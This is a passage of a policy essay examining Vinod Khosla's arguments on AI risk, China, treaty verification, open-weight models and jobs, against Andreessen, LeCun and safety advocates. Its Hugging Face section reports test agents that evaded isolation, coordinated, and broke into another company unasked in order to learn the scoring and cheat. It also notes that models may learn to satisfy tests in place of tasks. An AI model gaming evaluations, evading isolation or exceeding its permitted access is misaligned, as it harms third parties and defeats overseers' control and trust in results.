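Khosla's fear of China has the advantage of being about a known government. In the essay he cites the Chinese five-year plan that aims for AI leadership, and predicts that the leading country will spread its political values along with its products. He imagines Chinese bots privately persuading Western voters one at a time, and suspects that Beijing would enforce its idea of a good society with "Tiananmen square tactics". He also thinks that a China weakened by debt and an aging population would be more desperate to win. Gordon (2026) reports in *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla, a vocal Trump critic, agrees with the president* that in March 2026 Khosla was still describing a "techno-economic war" with China, and said he mostly agreed with President Trump's AI policy despite opposing him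 on much else.

A dictatorship that AI made impossible to overthrow would be an existential risk as effective altruists define the term, because humanity would permanently lose its future. But Khosla mostly describes something milder, a world in which China has the most economic and political influence. That would be bad for many people, but they would still be alive, and dominant powers have declined before.

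A person can fear both China taking the lead in AI and AI causing a catastrophe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has repeatedly called for export controls on chips so that democracies stay ahead of China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that he has also put the chance that AI goes "really quite catastrophically wrong", on the scale of human civilization, at 10% to 25%.

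More seriously, a race can increase the danger Khosla considers small. Safety testing takes time, and a developer that expects to lose if it falls a few months behind has a reason to cut the testing short. Khosla wants the West to build AI "that can fight its malicious counterparts", which works only if the West can control what it builds. An AI that escaped its developers' control would threaten both sides, whichever built it.

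How cautious the West can be depends on how far ahead it is. Gordon reported in March 2026 that models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax were approaching the performance of the leading American systems. He added that US restrictions on chip sales might have pushed China into making its own chips. The best downloadable Chinese models are still some months behind the strongest American ones. The United States would lose that lead if it alone paused for a year, so Khosla is probably right about a unilateral pause. But years of moving fast have not given the United States a large lead, which makes it more important to know whether the two countries could slow down together.

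### Whether anyone could check a treaty

Khosla calls AI treaties "pointless" because the use of AI "is not verifiable", whereas the use of a nuclear or biological weapon is obvious. He also says in his slides that Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin can't be trusted.

Arms control rarely relies on detecting the use of weapons, however. Inspectors count missiles and monitor uranium enrichment to catch violations before anyone fires a weapon. Biological weapons are a poor example for Khosla, because the 1972 convention that bans them has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret program after signing it. Governments also need inspectors mainly because they don't trust each other.

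AI resembles biological weapons in some respects and nuclear weapons in others. Nobody could monitor every use of a model that runs on an ordinary computer. But training one of the most advanced models takes many thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make, and data centers that use as much electricity as a town. Researchers have proposed registering those chips, inspecting the data centers, and attaching devices that record what kind of work the chips are doing without revealing trade secrets.

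Rival governments have not tried these ideas on each other, and some of the equipment does not yet exist in a form that both sides could trust. Better training methods also keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given level of ability, so a limit that works today could fail in a few years. The 2025 proposal for an agreement on superintelligence concedes that stopping the race would take coordination among "all relevant companies and governments", which would be very hard to achieve. Khosla could reasonably say that nobody has shown a treaty would work, but his claim that verification is impossible goes beyond the evidence, at least for the training of the largest models.

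### Understanding an instruction and following it

Khosla thinks the popular worry that a powerful AI will misunderstand what people want contradicts itself. Either AI can "understand and follow our direction" or it can't, he writes, and "we can't have it both ways". He argues that an AI smart enough to threaten people would also be smart enough to know what they meant. He allows that a fully independent AI might be dangerous for other reasons.

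The phrase "understand and follow" conflates two different things, since a con man can understand very well what his victim wants without acting on it. Safety advocates have made this reply for more than a decade, at first about a hypothetical machine whose programmers write its goal by hand and get it slightly wrong. As the machine becomes more intelligent, it learns exactly what they meant, but it still pursues the goal they wrote because that goal doesn't include doing what they intended.

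Critics correctly object that nobody builds language models like this. Developers train a model by rewarding outputs that score well, and the resulting systems follow ordinary requests far better than early writers on AI risk expected, which counts in Khosla's favor. But training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, which may not be the behavior the developers wanted. A model may learn to satisfy the test instead of doing the task, even when it can tell the two apart.

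The danger that doomers describe does not require the AI to be conscious or malevolent. Khosla cites LeCun's view that current systems lack the mechanisms needed for self-awareness. LeCun may be right, but a system without feelings can still do harm if it pursues the wrong goal effectively. Khosla makes the danger sound more like science fiction than it is by defining it as "sentient AI".

### The break-in at Hugging Face

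In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main purpose seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it. They recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task and went ahead anyway.

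The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied on AI agents for much of the analysis, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. Their broad findings are still not in doubt. The agents they were investigating understood the limits of their task and did not keep to them, which disproves the strong form of Khosla's argument about instructions.

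It also weakens his argument that many AIs would be unlikely to turn on humanity together, but less decisively. He expects a variety of AIs serving different interests, with each person's AI guarding against everyone else's. The attack shows that AIs run separately can still act together. But the agents were mostly copies of a single OpenAI model working on similar problems, so their cooperation doesn't show that systems from rival companies would combine. Still, a few companies make the leading models and run huge numbers of copies of each, so a world with billions of AIs could contain only a handful of kinds.

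The incident is weaker evidence about AIs with goals of their own. The agents were trying to score well on a test that people had set them, and the investigators did not find a plan to harm humanity. But the agents chose their own methods, including an attack on another company. Safety advocates have long predicted this pattern, in which a system pursues an ordinary goal by methods its developers would have forbidden. Whether it leads to catastrophe depends on how much more capable such systems become and whether people can still stop them. In this case, Hugging Face was able to shut out the remaining agents within days.

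Jerry Kaplan earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford. In an October 2026 interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, he called the idea that AI systems will "come alive", resent their exploitation and wipe out humanity "complete and absolute nonsense". Like Khosla, he is attacking the idea of a conscious rebellion, which most safety researchers do not predict. But he takes agents more seriously than chatbots, and the problems he considers real include cybersecurity and product liability. A skeptic like Kaplan can accept everything in the METR report and treat it as a security failure of the sort that better engineering and the threat of lawsuits usually reduce.

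Forecasters do expect serious harm from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey that ran from May to June 2026, before the break-in. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by the end of 2050. The institute's superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, put the chance at 70%. Harm on that scale is far short of extinction, and it could come from misuse or error as easily as from an AI with the wrong goals.

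## Where Khosla stands between accelerationists and safety advocates

Khosla's attacks on effective altruism make him sound like an accelerationist, but he disagrees with the accelerationists about nearly as much as he disagrees with the doomers. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes a useful comparison. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his firm, also known as a16z, published in June 2023, Andreessen called concern about AI risk an apocalypse "cult" and wrote that the greatest danger was China winning "global AI dominance". Khosla was saying much the same five months later. On most other questions the two men differ, and Khosla is sometimes closer to the safety advocates:

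| Question | Andreessen | Khosla | Many safety advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk | A confusion about what AI is | Real but very small | Large enough to justify slowing down |
| Safety research | Suspects its practitioners' motives | Wants much more public money for it | Want more money for it, and more time |
| Regulation | Existing laws are enough | Some, but later and not "aggressive" | Binding rules before dangerous systems exist |
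| Open-weight models | Anyone should be free to publish them | Keep the strongest from China | Often want the strongest withheld from everyone |
| China | The greatest danger, so race | The greatest danger, so race | A reason for chip controls, a treaty or both |
| Job losses | Will not happen | Massive, so redistribute income | No common view |

### Extinction, research and regulation

Andreessen thinks extinction by AI is impossible, which is a stronger claim than Khosla's. He calls the idea "a profound category error", arguing that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it won't come alive any more than a toaster will. But AI can do harm without being alive, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. Andreessen is more persuasive when he asks what evidence would prove the doomers wrong, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near.

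Andreessen describes AI safety researchers as "paid to be doomers", but Khosla wants the government to fund more of them. In his 2024 essay, he wrote that a substantial part of university research should go to AI safety and that the federal government should spend more on it. He told Rajvanshi that safety should be the main use of national research funding in universities. He also said his firm had invested in Symbolica, a British startup trying to build models whose workings people can inspect, though he admitted that its approach might fail.

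Andreessen sees no need for new AI laws because hacking, theft and making bioweapons are already crimes. This argument does not cover harm that no person intended. Khosla would require features such as "off switches" once researchers had developed and tested them. He also approved of President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. According to Newcomer, Khosla called the order "okay" two weeks after Biden signed it. By the following August he thought it "reasonably balanced". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

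Khosla's general rule, "no regulation before its time", is hard to apply because he does not say how lawmakers would know that the time has come. He thinks Europe has regulated itself out of the technology altogether, so he evidently considers acting too early a serious mistake. Safety advocates worry more about acting too late, after somebody has built a system that people cannot switch off. Most of them would welcome the research funding and off switches he favors. But research takes time, and Khosla does not want to slow development to allow for it. He has no other plan if the problem turns out to be harder than he expects.

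### Jobs

Andreessen's argument about jobs is standard economics. When a machine makes goods cheaper, people spend the savings on other things, and businesses hire workers to supply them. He considers the idea of a fixed amount of work a fallacy and concludes that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will".

Khosla thinks AI may break this pattern. Farm workers replaced by tractors could learn work that tractors could not do, but retraining is of little use if AI can do the new job as well. He predicts that AI will be able to do 80% of the work in 80% of jobs, though the timing has varied. Bergman's *OpenAI backer Vinod Khosla on why all the executive departures* gave it in October 2024 as 25 years. In March 2026, Khosla was saying that AI would be able to do 80% of jobs by 2030, according to *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla thinks 80% of jobs could vanish* (Munis, 2026). Both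 forecasts could be right, since employers can take decades to adopt what a machine can already do.

Khosla proposes a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. He would also abolish income tax from 2030 for people who earn less than $100,000 a year, which he says would exempt 125 million people. To replace the lost revenue, he would tax capital gains, the profits from selling investments, at the same rate as wages. Senator Maria Cantwell, who shared a panel with him that month, was reluctant to discuss restructuring the tax code and said Congress was better at dealing with the near term.

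### The dispute over open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so that anyone can run or modify it. Khosla opposed releasing powerful models this way before the board episode, arguing that China would use them. His best-known argument about it came in March 2024, after Elon Musk sued OpenAI and Khosla posted a message supporting the company. Andreessen replied by accusing him of "lobbying to ban open source". According to *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024), Khosla answered, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" He added that AI was more serious for national security than the atomic bomb.

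Andreessen took the comparison with the Manhattan Project literally. The project had armed guards and security vetting, he wrote, whereas OpenAI had "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", and he assumed that China was already copying American laboratories' work every night. He then dismissed the comparison as absurd, because "AI isn't nukes, it's math". His point about security was still a good one, because keeping a model's parameters private does not keep them from China if Chinese spies can steal them. Khosla agreed, as many safety advocates do, that the government should provide and require cyber protection for the most advanced AI.

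Yann LeCun then objected to people lobbying governments to limit open-source AI. Some, he wrote, "invoke military and economic security" and others "the fantasy of existential risk". Khosla makes the first argument and many safety advocates make the second, but they support similar limits on open-source AI. Safety advocates worry that users can remove the safeguards from a published model, and that its developer can never recall it. In another exchange, reported by The Free Press Journal, LeCun said that the benefits of openness far outweigh the risk of China having access, and that AI models are "more like Linux or Wikipedia" than a doomsday device.

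Events since then have weakened Khosla's case. Chinese companies now publish strong models, and Gordon reports that these have become more popular with developers and businesses around the world. Airbnb's customer-service chatbot, for example, runs on Alibaba's Qwen model. Khosla wanted America to keep its best models private so that it would have more influence than China, but some of that influence has gone to the Chinese companies that gave their models away. This doesn't mean American companies should have published everything, since Meta did publish its leading models in 2023 and 2024, and Chinese developers were free to learn from them.

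### What the OpenAI stake proves

LeCun attributed Khosla's position to his stake in OpenAI and called him "quite paranoid about China". Khosla accepted the description but rejected the claim about his stake. As evidence, he cited his lobbying for a tax on carried interest, the share of a fund's profits that goes to its managers, even though the venture capital industry's association opposed the tax. He wrote in his reply, which The Free Press Journal reported, that he keeps his own interests separate from his view of what the country needs.

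Khosla's plan for capital gains counts in his favor because it would be expensive for people like him. He says those who make more than $10 million a year pay 40% of that tax. But being willing to pay more tax does not show that he is impartial about OpenAI, and people are poor judges of their own bias. A better test would be whether he has supported an AI policy that would cost OpenAI a great deal. Taxpayers would fund the safety research he wants, an off switch would probably be cheap, and limits on open-weight models would remove some of OpenAI's competition.

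A biased investor would produce that pattern, but so would an investor who had put money into OpenAI because he already held these beliefs. Khosla says that fear of China was one of his reasons for investing. A stake in OpenAI also doesn't determine what someone thinks about openness. As Reilly (2024) noted in The Markup, Andreessen was also an OpenAI investor, and he disagreed with Khosla on the issue. Andreessen's firm had also invested in Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, and LeCun worked for Meta, whose strategy depended on publishing models.

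Khosla's conflict of interest matters most when he asks readers to trust his judgment. He told Rajvanshi he believes none of the major developers is ignoring safety, and he judges extinction to be about as unlikely as an asteroid strike. Readers have good reason to discount both claims. The conflict matters much less for arguments that outsiders can check, such as his argument about whether inspectors could verify an AI treaty.

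### Politicians, weapons and public fear

In 2026 Khosla aimed most of his criticism at politicians. Senator Bernie Sanders told a town hall at Stanford on 20 February that AI was advancing faster than economic and political systems could absorb it. Sanders also doubted that everyone would benefit, because people had made the same promise about earlier technologies while wealth became more concentrated. Khosla responded on X that "morons" like Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna would "stop all the good AI can do to protect their religion", according to the Indian American news site American Bazaar. Khosla presumably meant socialism by "religion", since he goes on to call them socialists in the post.

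Yet Khosla gives much the same warning in his 2024 essay. He describes a possible world in which "a small elite thrives" while everyone else faces economic instability, and he calls for redistribution to prevent this. He differs from Sanders mainly in wanting to develop the technology first and share the proceeds as they arrive, a plan that depends on redistribution nobody has enacted.

A week later he was more generous to Anthropic. Semafor's *Anthropic holds firm in DoD face-off over military AI* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had threatened to cancel $200 million of contracts unless the company allowed the use of its AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused. Khosla posted that he admired the company for "sticking by their principles" but disagreed with the principle. In the post, quoted in Haider's *Vinod Khosla Backs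 Autonomous AI Weapons Amid Anthropic-Pentagon Showdown* (2026), he did not mention surveillance but wrote, "Putin won't fight fair so we should have autonomous AI weapons for sure."

Amodei objected partly on practical grounds, saying that using existing AI for these purposes would put American soldiers and civilians at risk. Putin's lack of scruples doesn't answer this objection, because an unreliable weapon endangers its owner whatever the enemy does. Khosla's praise is still striking, given Anthropic's links to effective altruism and his earlier comments about OpenAI's directors. One difference is that Amodei founded the company whose future he was risking, and Khosla trusts founders.

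At a conference in Washington on 24 March, Khosla predicted that "fear of AI" would be the biggest issue of the 2028 presidential election. He called politics the greatest danger to AI adoption and gave the example of a New York bill that would ban AI from giving medical or legal advice. His argument about delay is strongest here, because such a law would keep existing systems from people who might have no doctor or lawyer.

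But doomers may not be the main cause of public fear of AI. Matthew Adelstein, an effective altruist writer, told Roytburg that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and job losses, and much less about extinction. If so, Khosla's prediction that AI will soon be able to do 80% of jobs probably frightens voters more than Eliezer Yudkowsky's warnings about extinction do. Khosla said on the same panel that there would be "massive job dislocation" and that he did not know whether new kinds of jobs would appear.

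In July, Musk predicted that money would not matter by 2036 because AI and robots would make everything abundant. Khosla replied that this would be true "only if the politics permits this great abundance", and linked to his 2024 essay. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*, took this as a warning that abundance could turn into a dystopia if governments failed to share it. That reading fits the essay, but the post could equally mean that politicians might block the technology, as Khosla had said in March. He appears to fear both, which creates conflicting demands on government, since he needs one strong enough to redistribute a large part of the economy but restrained enough to leave AI development alone.

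### The wider attack on effective altruism

The Trump adviser David Sacks went further than Khosla, accusing effective altruists of using "propaganda money" to turn the American public against AI. He cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The poll does not show that donations caused this gap, and Americans had plenty of other reasons to distrust technology companies. Open Philanthropy, the foundation Sacks was mainly attacking, replied that it supported nonpartisan work to manage AI's risks and realize its "huge potential upsides".

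By September 2026, "effective altruist" had become an insult in conservative commentary. The Washington Free Beacon editorial *Hey Dario* (2026) applied the term to Amodei and called him the most annoying chief executive in the country. Some campaigners for a pause in AI development have the opposite complaint, that the movement is too close to the AI companies. Both sides can find evidence, because effective altruist donors have funded both safety research inside OpenAI and Anthropic and groups that want strict regulation.

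### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" development, which would give them the option of slowing down later. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who fired Sam Altman, was among the supporters.

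Amodei went further on 12 September, writing that the industry must improve its models more slowly. Altman and Musk agreed the same day, according to CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026). "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," Altman wrote in a post quoted in Gupta's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow* (2026). Two years earlier, Khosla had told Bergman, "Sam is a big fan of speed. I'm a big fan of speed." On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their systems may become.

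Khosla usually objects that slowing down would let China win. Amodei tried to address this by asking Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling. Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Trump rejected it too, saying that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Khosla had said in March that he mostly agreed with Trump's AI policy. But Trump had by then relaxed some restrictions on exports to China and considered letting Nvidia sell it a limited number of AI processors, so Amodei was taking a harder line on chips than Trump.

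Some safety advocates think Amodei concedes too much to the race. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making AI safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. Like Khosla, he takes Chinese competition seriously, but they disagree about whether a deal is worth attempting and how bad the alternative would be.

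Khosla does not appear to have responded publicly to any of these calls by early December 2026. They are awkward for him because he has long argued that founders understand their companies better than academics and outside directors do. Altman, Brockman, Amodei and Musk all founded AI companies, and all now favor slowing down or setting limits. He could answer that they have commercial motives. Albergotti (2026) suggests this in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, observing that an expensive race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. But Khosla would then be explaining other people's opinions by their investments, and he objected when LeCun did that to him.
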